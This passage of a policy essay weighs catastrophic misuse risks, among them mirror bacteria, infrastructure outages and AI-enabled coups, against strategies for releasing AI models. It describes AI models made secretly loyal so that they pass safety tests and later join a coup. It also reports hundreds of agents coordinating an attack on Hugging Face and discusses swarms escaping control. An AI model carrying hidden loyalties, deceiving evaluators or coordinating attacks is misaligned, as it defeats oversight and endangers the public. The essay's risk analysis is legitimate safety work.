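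If this analysis is right, mirror bacteria would spread on their own, faster than people could respond, and cause irreversible harm. They could also destroy much of the food supply that survivors would need. But no one could make them today, with or without AI. Adamala and colleagues thought the ability was probably at least a decade away. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that progress in AI and synthetic biology is bringing it closer, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* warns that falling costs could allow a wider range of people to try.

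BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) quotes David Perrin, a biochemist who thinks the evidence that mirror bacteria would evade immune systems is weak. In some animal studies, short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses. Perrin also expects several common antibiotics to work against mirror bacteria, and thinks drug-resistant natural germs are a greater threat. These are serious objections to the claim that human patients would be defenceless, but they are weaker against the ecological worry, because treating a whole forest with antibiotics isn't feasible. Researchers can settle some of the dispute by testing how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, without making a mirror organism.

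Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of the 2024 warning, points out that mirror molecules are very useful without being very dangerous, and that the reverse is true of mirror bacteria. A ban on the bacteria would therefore forgo few benefits. It is harder to decide how early research toward them should stop. Some scientists would forbid anyone to build a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, while others want one for making drugs. Oehm argues against allowing all work short of the final step, because even a small violation would then put the world at risk.

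A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 on dangerous research extends it to the creation of mirror organisms, according to Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. But Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes the policy as a ban on federal funding, so a private laboratory with no federal money could apparently still try to create them. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends working with China, and argues that secrecy can't prevent mirror life because the materials and expertise are spread around the world.

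### Losing power, water and communications together

Restarting a power grid depends on telephones and fuel deliveries, which themselves need electricity. An attack that kept power, water and communications down together for months would destroy much of what society needs to recover.

Puerto Rico came close to this in September 2017, when Hurricane Maria cut off the whole island's electricity, most of its mobile phone network and much of its water supply. Some customers waited about 11 months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people died by the following February than normally would have, or about one resident in 1,100. The same rate across the United States would mean about 300,000 deaths. The US toll could be much higher, because Puerto Rico received crews, generators and supplies from the mainland, and a country that lost these services everywhere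 at once would have less outside help.

On the other hand, Puerto Rican society didn't collapse, and the island eventually rebuilt. A hurricane breaks thousands of poles and lines, while a cyberattack may leave most of the equipment intact. An attacker would probably have to damage many large transformers or pumps to cause an outage of several months.

Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* relays an October 2026 Axios report that many AI industry insiders expected an AI catastrophe within six to twelve months, most likely a cyberattack that knocks out financial services, internet access or even power and water. This is only an expectation, and the country could recover from such an outage if it lasted two days.

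### Seizing power with AI

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Enough lawmakers still got into the building to vote against martial law less than three hours later. He lifted it before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. In its ruling, the court credited citizens' resistance and the half-hearted way soldiers and police carried out their orders.

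AI could remove this last protection. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to help. If AI-controlled robots replaced the soldiers and obeyed only the head of state, a coup would need far fewer willing people, and in the extreme case one might be enough.

The loyalty could also be secret. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of the staff with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him or her. Those models then do the same to their successors. Years later, an army buys robots that pass every safety test and then take part in a coup. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or hack into military systems. That would make secret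 loyalties easier to hide, because outside inspectors would have weaker tools than the group they were inspecting.

The most likely perpetrators are therefore heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies, not anonymous criminals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised a similar worry at the UN Security Council in September 2026. According to Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, Altman warned that one company, individual or country could use powerful AI to impose its interests on others.

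Such a coup might be impossible to reverse. Strikes can bring down a government that needs workers, but AI could do the strikers' jobs. Forethought suggests that the new rulers might stay in power indefinitely by using AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because it requires the systems to remain loyal for generations and both foreign governments and domestic rebels to lack AI that could challenge them.

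All these scenarios also require AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025. Forethought acknowledges that people disagree widely about whether and when such AI will arrive, though many researchers and industry leaders think it plausible within the next five or ten years.

The safeguards have to work against the people in charge. Forethought recommends that outside experts search models for secret loyalties, and that security controls bind even senior executives. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, and no single person should be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. A president determined to seize power might remove some of these safeguards first, but other people could still object at that point.

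### AI agents that nobody controls

Someone misusing AI could also deliberately release AI agents that keep attacking computers, copying themselves and finding new places to run, even if that person later wanted them to stop.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known prediction about such a swarm in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was thinking of agents that act against their developers' wishes, but a similarly capable swarm could presumably do as much damage if somebody released it deliberately.

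Amodei's concern came partly from the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. According to Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents began communicating on a message board, and around 700 of them coordinated an attack. This was a loss of control rather than misuse, and it happened during a safety test for which OpenAI had switched off the models' protective filters. The incident shows that hundreds of agents can work together on an attack, but not that they could have survived for long outside OpenAI's computers. Amodei accepts that the economic damage was minimal.

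Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that security specialists disagreed about Amodei's warning. Greg Notch, of the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions skip the steps between the concept and reality. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it consists of so many networks and technologies. Others were closer to Amodei. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, since they would only need to compromise a few widely used software suppliers.

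Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, made what seems the most useful objection. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, but AI agents need models and a lot of computing power. A commercial provider can cut them off, and an attacker who uses an open-weight model has to pay for computers to run it. If one agent cost $1 an hour (an invented figure), 10,000 of them would cost about $88 million a year.

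This limit is real but may be weak. BabidiGhost's agent cost very little in AI fees, and the operation continued after its provider cut off access. Agents could also steal the money or computing power they needed. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the abilities AI would need to escape human control, but not at the required level. The safety report came out in February, five months before the Hugging Face incident.

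Software can keep running after its makers lose control of it. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers starting in late 2008. Security companies and internet authorities cut its makers off from most of the machines, yet it was still on hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later. It was only a nuisance by then, partly because it couldn't develop new ways to spread, which an AI agent might be able to do.

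A loss of $300 billion, Amodei's figure, would not by itself be unrecoverable. It would be about 30 times the estimated damage from NotPetya, but only about 0.3 percent of a year's world output. Released agents would be too dangerous to leave to recovery if they could reinfect computers faster than people cleaned them, or keep disrupting the networks needed to organise the repairs. Nobody has shown that current agents can do either for long.

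### A rough classification

The confidence levels below are judgements about whether society could rely on recovery if the misuse happened, not about how likely the misuse is.

| Misuse | Warning signs | Can society rely on recovery? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly transmissible, lethal engineered pathogen | Spreads by itself, irreversible, outruns the response; may kill essential workers | No | High |
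| Mirror bacteria | Spread by themselves, irreversible, outrun the response; may destroy food supplies | No | Moderate, because nobody has tested the key claims on a real organism |
| Failure of power, water and communications across a country for months | Destroys the means of recovery, probably outruns the response | Probably not | Moderate |
| The same failure for a few days | Some irreversible deaths | Yes, for services | Moderate |
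| Completed seizure of power using AI far beyond today's | Removes the institutions able to correct it, possibly irreversible | No | Moderate, because there is no precedent |
| Released AI agents | Spread by themselves, may outrun the response | Probably, for current agents | Low |
| Chemical attack on one city | Irreversible deaths | Borderline: yes for the country, no for the victims | Moderate |
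| Data theft from thousands of companies | Nobody can recall the copies | Mostly | High |

The chemical attack is borderline because the poison doesn't reproduce, and the rest of the country can send doctors and supplies. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, shows what such a recovery can look like. The leak was not a deliberate attack, but it killed thousands of people in a large city. Bhopal has since grown, but many survivors remained ill and were still campaigning for compensation decades later.

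A chemical attack that killed 5,000 people could be unacceptable even though the country would survive and recover. Governments should work hard to prevent such attacks because of the deaths they would cause. Attacks on ten cities in the same week might also threaten the country's ability to recover, because they could overwhelm the responders.

### The ruin argument

Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argue in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool for losses nobody can recover from, which they call "ruin". A gambler who loses a tenth of his money can play again tomorrow, but one who loses everything can't, however good tomorrow's odds are.

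Small chances of ruin add up if people keep taking them. Under Sotos's survival formula, which treats each year as independent, a yearly chance of 0.1 percent grows to about 9.5 percent over a century, 63 percent over 1,000 years and more than 99 percent over 5,000. Several dangers at once shorten these periods, so ten independent dangers of 0.1 percent a year each would reach a combined 63 percent in a century.

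Averages can hide the risk of a loss that society can't recover from. Suppose a technology makes a society 3 percent richer every year but carries a 1 percent yearly chance of destroying it. After a century, the society's average wealth across all possible outcomes is seven times what it started with, even though the society has been destroyed in 63 percent of them. The average is high only because the society is 19 times as rich in the outcomes where it survives.

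Taleb and colleagues apply this reasoning only to harm that can spread through a whole system. They think ordinary risk management is enough where the damage stays local. By that standard, mirror bacteria and the worst pathogens would qualify, but a chemical attack on one city would not.

The usual objection to precaution is that it has risks of its own. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle would forbid every course of action, including precaution itself. If a government delays for ten years an AI system that would have saved 1,000 lives a year through medical research, 10,000 people die who would have been saved. There may also be a risk of ruin whether or not a government takes precautions. The delayed AI might have helped stop a natural pandemic, and a surveillance system meant to catch would-be mass murderers might enable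 a future dictatorship.

Defenders of the ruin argument can reply that it calls for narrow restrictions. A ban on mirror bacteria would still let scientists make mirror molecules for drugs, and a chatbot that refuses to help make a dangerous virus can still help with nearly all other medical research. The reply works well in these two cases, but it is a much weaker defense of stopping AI development altogether, which would give up many benefits and some protection against other disasters.

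A strict rule against any chance of ruin can't be right either, since almost everything people do has some tiny chance of contributing to it. A yearly chance of one in a trillion adds up to only about one in a million over a million years, and it would be foolish to give up much to avoid that. So people still have to estimate the probability, however roughly, and ask for a plausible account of how the harm would happen.

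The total risk also does not approach certainty if the yearly chance falls fast enough. If the yearly chance starts at 0.1 percent and halves every decade, the total for all future time is only about 2 percent. That gives people a reason to accept a temporary restriction while they make the technology safer, even if they would reject a permanent one.

### Whether humanity would recover from collapse

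Some catastrophes might destroy modern civilisation without killing everyone, and the survivors might rebuild it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg discuss this possibility in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). They describe three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Extinction requires all three to fail, so its probability is:

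P(extinction) = P(start) × P(becomes global, if it starts) × P(kills everyone, if global)

Halving any of the three factors halves the risk of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend working on all the layers, particularly since further effort on any one eventually brings smaller gains.

The last layer may be strong. In a 2020 analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez considered disasters that killed between 50 and 99.99 percent of the population, the worst of which would leave about 800,000 people. She thought it unlikely that any would lead directly to extinction, though she was less confident about the worst. Survivors would also have advantages their ancestors lacked, such as libraries, domesticated crops and large amounts of refined metal. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), thinks they would probably industrialise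 again, but worries that people are using up the easily mined coal that would help them.

This evidence is less reassuring for the worst kinds of misuse, because it mostly applies only if the cause of the collapse goes away. Mirror bacteria might stay in the soil for as long as there were people to infect. A permanent dictatorship might leave everyone alive and all the factories running, with nobody free to change the government. The libraries that helped survivors rebuild might also preserve the instructions for making the pathogen that killed everyone else.

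Even a strong last layer would do nothing for the people who die before it matters. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone starts a catastrophe, a 10 percent chance that it becomes global, and a 1 percent chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. The chance of extinction over a century is then only about 0.1 percent, but the chance of at least one global catastrophe is 9.5 percent. If each one killed a tenth of today's population, the expected toll would be about 80 million, compared with about 8 million from extinction. (These inputs are invented, and the calculation counts only deaths, not future generations who would never be born.)

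Someone who gives great weight to those future generations has good reason to care whether humanity could rebuild. But on these figures, even a perfect last layer would prevent only about a tenth of the expected deaths. The other 80 million people would die in catastrophes that humanity survived. A regulator who has to justify a limit to the people exposed to the danger can hardly call the risk acceptable on the grounds that others would repopulate the world.

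## Choosing between restricting access and building defences

Most people would lose nothing from a ban on building mirror bacteria. Restricting an AI model is harder to justify, because a model that could help one person attack a hospital could also help thousands of people protect their hospitals. Developers and governments have to decide who may use such a model, and how soon.

### Five ways to release a model

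| Option | Who gets access | Misuse it suits | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone, permanently | Harm that society can repair, or where defenders gain more than attackers | Nobody can recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards |
| General access with safeguards | Any customer, with monitoring | Frequent crimes of moderate size, such as fraud | The model refuses some legitimate requests, and some criminals evade the safeguards |
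| Verified defenders first | Selected organisations | Attacks through flaws that defenders can fix in time | Small organisations may have to wait |
| Delay | Nobody outside the developer, for a fixed period | Harm for which a defence is on its way | Everyone loses the benefits in the meantime |
| Indefinite restriction | Very few people, or nobody | Harm too severe to leave to recovery, with no defence in sight | Somebody must enforce it for ever, and gains power by doing so |

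Open release has benefits that the other options can't fully match. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) points out that users can depend on an open-weight model because the developer can't change or withdraw it. Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

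A developer that restricts access to a model can loosen the restrictions later, but one that publishes the weights can't take them back. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) therefore proposes tiers of access, in which a developer opens a model further only when it has credible evidence that it can manage the risks. Licence terms are a weak substitute for restricting access. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used them for military purposes.

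A company that keeps its weights private can restrict one subject and leave the rest available, for example by refusing detailed questions about dangerous viruses while still helping customers write software. Developers of open-weight models may be able to do something similar by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that a fairly small model trained this way resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing biology, although it could still use that information if a user supplied it. Restricting help with cyberattacks would be harder, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

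If defenders are to get access before others, someone must decide who counts as a defender. A large software company can easily prove that it qualifies, but the volunteers who helped repair PHP in October 2026 might have found this harder, even though a large share of the world's websites depended on their work.

Delay also leads to more deaths if the model is useful enough. In the earlier example of an AI system that saves 1,000 lives a year through medical research, a three-month delay would mean about 250 more deaths. The delay may still be worthwhile, but only if somebody uses the three months to build defences.

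### The case for nonproliferation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that governments should keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, as with nuclear material. They propose limiting access only when a capability helps attackers more than defenders and the harm could grow to a catastrophic scale. If the capability favours attackers but the harm stays local, they consider the right policy debatable. They would let capabilities that favour defenders spread widely.

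They put engineered pathogens in this last group because a disease can spread before anyone develops a treatment, and attacks on critical infrastructure because operators may leave known flaws unrepaired for years. Defenders have to protect the whole system, because an attacker needs only one flaw.

They propose three kinds of control:

- **Chips.** Sellers would need a licence that records who receives each high-end AI chip, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed there. Chips could also detect that they had crossed a border without permission and switch themselves off.
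- **Information.** Companies would protect model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees. Governments would agree not to allow the release of open-weight models with the skills of an expert virologist.
- **Use.** Companies would train models to refuse dangerous requests and filter what goes in and out. They would check customers' identities, so that a virologist could get help that an anonymous user could not.

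Several layers of safeguards can work even if each one is imperfect. Suppose three safeguards each stop 90 percent of dangerous attempts. If they fail independently, only 1 attempt in 1,000 gets through all three, but if the same tricks defeat all of them, 1 in 10 might.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect American companies to keep their models secret from China. They think security that strong would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They rely instead on the two countries' common interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists, who threaten both. An agreement to do this is conceivable, since the two countries have cooperated on weapons of mass destruction before. It would be essential, because Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open-weight models and American law can't stop them.

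The argument for restricting access is strongest for biology. A government that restricts a model unnecessarily loses some research but can lift the restriction later, whereas one that wrongly allows the model's weights to be released may face an epidemic and can't get the weights back.

### The case against relying on nonproliferation

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint. If someone leaks a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train a similar one, the protection fails for everyone at once. They prefer to spread defences across society, so that an attacker who gets past one still meets others.

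The three controls that Hendrycks and colleagues propose aren't independent. Once a capable model's weights are public, users can remove its safeguards and ignore identity checks. Chip controls don't help much either, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes a related objection, that AI lacks an input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium.

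Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about state power. They regard a government intervention as more "extraordinary", and so in need of a stronger justification, the more of these features it has:

1. It restricts people because of harm that officials expect, before anyone has demonstrated it.
2. It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that criminals misuse.
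3. It avoids normal lawmaking, for example by using emergency powers.

As open-weight models improved, a government committed to nonproliferation would have to restrict more of them, and might end up deciding what researchers can publish. This worry has some precedent in the 1990s, when the American government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

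The second feature doesn't by itself show that a restriction is wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan support stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA, even though DNA manufacturers aren't responsible for what terrorists do with it. Screening is easier to justify because it stops few legitimate orders and applies to a physical product that an attacker needs. How much lawful activity a restriction blocks seems to matter more than whether it falls on the culprit.

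Their third objection is that nonproliferation distracts governments from better defences. *AI as Normal Technology*, their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that controls on dangerous materials protect people whether or not a terrorist used AI. It also warns that restrictions could leave most businesses dependent on a few models, and so exposed to the same flaws. Computer worms spread quickly in the 2000s for a similar reason, since so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

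The main weakness of their alternative is political. They acknowledge that the American government has done little to build resilience, and explain that doing so requires laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a company with one order. If governments reject restrictions and then fail to fund defences, society will have neither. Their essays show that resilience would be better than restrictions if governments built it, but give little reason to expect that they will.

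### Using the time before a capability spreads

Toner accepts that AI may soon help terrorists carry out attacks that kill thousands or millions of people. She rejects indefinite nonproliferation because a given capability quickly becomes cheap. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching last year's best model falls. If the cost of a given capability fell by two-thirds every year (an invented rate), one that first cost $100 million would cost about $1.2 million after four years and $15,000 after eight.

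A government can monitor the world's most advanced AI projects by watching a small number of enormous data centres. But to stop anyone from using AI to attack a power grid, it must prevent access to a fixed level of capability, which more people can afford each year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best models' performance within about a year.

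Toner would therefore use the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability spreads, to build defences. Developers can lengthen this buffer by keeping new models private for a while, and researchers can do so by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps novices.

Defenders may also have better models than attackers during this period. A company could use this year's best model to find the flaws that criminals will find next year with an open-weight one. Toner thinks this will work in some cases, but only as one defence among several.

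She also admits that her strategy could fail if several new dangers arrived within a few years, or if a new technique suddenly made already-public models much better at hacking. The second possibility looks realistic. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, used the same base model for GLM-5.3 as for GLM-5.2 and improved it only through further training. The company's page, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the new model's cyber skills grew faster than expected and its scores on tests of exploiting flaws were more than double its predecessor's. The older model's weights were already public, so someone else with enough skill and money might have made a similar improvement.

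Toner and supporters of nonproliferation may disagree less than it seems. Many of the supporters she questions turn out to want a delay of a year or two, which she would mostly support. Kapoor and Narayanan also think short restrictions could help defenders prepare. The serious dispute is about what to do if the delay ends before the defences are ready.

### Defensive technology and stronger policing

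In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as air filters, vaccines and secure software, so that people develop them first. He thinks the offence-defence balance affects politics as well as safety, because people need a powerful authority to protect them when attacking is easy, and must then trust it. He argues that easier defence would let small communities protect themselves without first agreeing on who is trustworthy.

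This argument works best for technologies that are of little use to attackers, such as air filters. It works less well for software that finds flaws, which attackers can use too. Defences also take time to build. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin accepted that they might not be enough if AI advanced very quickly. As a last resort, he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

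Bostrom considers a case with no adequate defence, in which anyone could cheaply destroy a city using common materials. Governments would then have to catch would-be attackers while they were still preparing. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI systems flag suspicious behaviour to human officers. At his illustrative price of $140 per person per year, this would cost about 1 percent of world output. The monitoring would have to cover every country, since a single attacker in an unmonitored country could still cause a global disaster.

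Even a very accurate system would flag many innocent people. Suppose one person in a million plans mass murder, and the system catches every plotter but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other people. It would flag around 8 million innocent people worldwide, or about 1,000 for every real plotter. Officers would have to investigate them all without treating them as guilty.

Bostrom acknowledges that extreme policing could help a dictator stay in power, perhaps permanently. His argument gives a reason to accept such policing only if a technology is ruinous, easy to use and impossible to defend against. Nobody has shown that current AI provides such a technology.

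This possibility is also a reason to support narrow restrictions early. If governments can delay a dangerous capability by controlling a few laboratories, they may never have to consider monitoring everyone.

### How long society is exposed

A simple calculation helps to compare these strategies. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a private model. Then:

Months exposed = D − L − W

Here, D is how long a defence takes to build, L is how long open-weight models take to match the capability, and W is how far in advance defenders start work. If the result is zero or less, the defence is ready in time. If defences take 12 months, open-weight models catch up in 4, and nobody starts early, society is exposed for 8 months.

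| Change | D | L | W | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Developers delay open release by 3 months | 12 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Defenders start 3 months earlier | 12 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Defenders finish 3 months faster | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| All three | 9 | 7 | 3 | 0, with a month to spare |
| Defenders start 3 months late | 12 | 4 | −3 | 11 |

The three improvements have the same effect in the formula, but they aren't equally reliable. A delay works only if every capable developer joins in. If four companies wait and a fifth publishes its weights, the fifth determines when the capability spreads. Starting early helps only if the forecast is correct. Faster defence doesn't need competitors to cooperate, and it protects people against attacks that don't involve AI.

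The value of L is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026, using an index that combines many tests, that open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For cyber skills, AISI estimated in July that the lag was 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch's estimate for cyber skills, published in October, was 6 to 7 months.

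The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones that developers are less able to prepare for, and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private tests. That would turn a four-month lag into nearly eight months, and the eight months of exposure into a little over four. But some of the difference may arise because outside companies run the open-weight models badly.

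A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when the best models are improving quickly. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, still judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In those four months, closed models had made some of the largest advances AISI had ever measured, and AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict how soon open-weight models would match them.

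Real defences take anything from weeks to years. The table assumes that work begins when the capability appears.

| Defence | Documented time | Months exposed with a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing half of known flaws after a fix is available | 55 days | 0 | 0 |
| Repairing 92 percent of them | About 12 months | 8 | 5 |
| Bringing the 2026 American policy on DNA screening into full effect | About 11 months | 7 | 4 |
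| Writing the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive into national law | 21 months allowed | 17 | 14 |
| Replacing a large power transformer | 24 months or more | At least 20 | At least 17 |

The first two figures come from Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches, which examined critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Half the flaws were gone in under two months, but about 8 percent remained after a year, so an average can mislead. The EU's figure is optimistic because most member countries missed the deadline.

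A lag of 4 to 7 months is therefore long enough for well-run organisations to install existing updates, but much too short to pass a law or replace equipment from scratch. Governments have to start slow defences before a dangerous model appears, or restrict access for much longer than developers usually do.

The formula doesn't account for some criminals who don't have to wait for open-weight models because they can trick a closed model into helping them, as BabidiGhost did. It also doesn't account for new capabilities that keep arriving. If a new danger appears every four months and each defence takes a year, defenders have to run three programmes at once, often with the same staff.

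Most importantly, the formula applies only if a defence exists. If nobody knows how to protect forests from mirror bacteria, D has no upper limit, and a three-month delay only postpones the danger. A short restriction makes sense when it gives people time to finish a defence. Otherwise, the choice is between a lasting restriction and accepting the risk.

### Staged access in 2026

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 tested the strategy of giving defenders access first. The restriction seems to have given them more time. In a joint British and American test in July, Kimi K3, then the leading open-weight model on cyber tasks, was still far behind the best American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Epoch found that GLM-5.3, launched in August, had reached the level of closed models from six to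 seven months before its launch. That dates the comparable closed models to roughly February, before Mythos Preview existed.

But defenders published few repairs in that time. Project Glasswing had produced only 217 public fixes by early November, nearly seven months after it began. A longer delay would help little if people still couldn't check the findings and repair the software. The case supports Toner's claim that extra time is valuable and Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that restriction is no substitute for building defences. It doesn't show what criminals would have done with an unrestricted Mythos Preview.

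OpenAI combined two of the options for GPT-6 Astra, which in September became the first model it rated "critical" for cyber risk under its own safety policy. Customers got a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later. Most people can therefore use the model for ordinary work, but the arrangement is safe only if users can't bypass the refusals and nobody steals the weights.

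Z.ai took a weaker version of the same approach with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company gave selected security partners access first and delayed publishing the weights by two weeks. Z.ai normally publishes its models, so this shows that even open-weight developers may accept some delay. But in the example above, two weeks would cut the exposure only from 8 months to 7.5. Verizon found that about 85 percent of critical flaws remained unrepaired a month after a fix was available, which means few organisations could have finished much work in two weeks.

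Epoch later demonstrated the danger of publishing such a model. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in their code before users receive them, which can leave even a well-maintained browser vulnerable for a short time. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers can respond by shortening the delay, which is much easier than persuading every AI company to withhold its weights.

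People still disagree about how serious the threat from open-weight models is. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned after GLM-5.3's launch that models like it would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with these models, so it has a commercial interest in restricting them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news article, cites the July test of Kimi K3 to suggest that the threat may be overstated. The results are somewhat reassuring about Kimi K3's abilities, but its safeguards did not block offensive work in that test.

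Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Both may be right, but about different victims, since Hugging Face has far more technical staff than a rural hospital.

Government policy mostly leaves these decisions to companies. According to The Next Web, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones. The EU's voluntary code asks developers of both open and closed models to assess risks before release. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that China's rules for generative AI focused more on matters such as content and intellectual property than on the dangers of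 advanced models. They also found no common standard for when a developer should publish weights, so one company could freely release a model that another considered too dangerous. A policy that restricts only closed models, where a developer can still correct a mistake, doesn't cover open releases, which nobody can reverse.

### What would change each side's mind

None of these writers gives a full list of evidence that would change their view, but their arguments imply some.

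Hendrycks and colleagues should relax their position on cyberattacks if hospitals and utilities began fixing software flaws nearly as fast as browser developers do. They should also reconsider if open-weight models kept appearing on schedule despite strict controls on chips, since the controls would have drawbacks but few benefits. To relax their position on biology, they would need good evidence that expert models don't help novices in the laboratory, or that new defences can stop an outbreak early.

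Five years without a major human-caused epidemic would barely help anyone decide whether the annual chance of one was 1.5 percent or 0.3 percent. The chance of five years without one would be 93 percent at the higher rate and 98.5 percent at the lower. People could learn much more from laboratory trials and failed attempts.

Kapoor and Narayanan write that restricting the spread of cyber capabilities would be counterproductive unless the offence-defence balance changes. They should therefore change their view if losses kept rising at organisations that had good AI tools and enough staff to use them. They should also take nonproliferation more seriously if open-weight models fell several years behind the best closed models, because restrictions would then give defenders time to build defences that take years. A technology that could cause ruin, with no physical bottleneck for defenders to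 guard, would challenge their position more than any increase in ordinary cybercrime.

Toner's strategy depends on the adaptation buffer being long enough to be useful. If the lag shrank to a few weeks, there would be almost no buffer. Longer restrictions would become practical if the lag stopped shrinking and the cost of copying a capability stopped falling. Glasswing is an early warning that people may not finish the work even when they have the time. If that happened repeatedly with well-funded programmes, she would have to choose between longer restrictions and accepting more harm.

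Buterin should doubt his approach if tools built for defence regularly helped attackers more than defenders, or arrived years too late. He has said he would next consider a temporary cut in computing power.

Bostrom's case for extreme policing would weaken if researchers kept finding affordable defences against the most destructive technologies. His critics would have to reconsider if someone demonstrated a cheap, easy method of mass killing that was impossible to defend against. By then it might be too late to build a policing system with proper limits on its power, so opponents of extreme policing have a particular reason to want DNA screening, cleaner air and faster repairs now.
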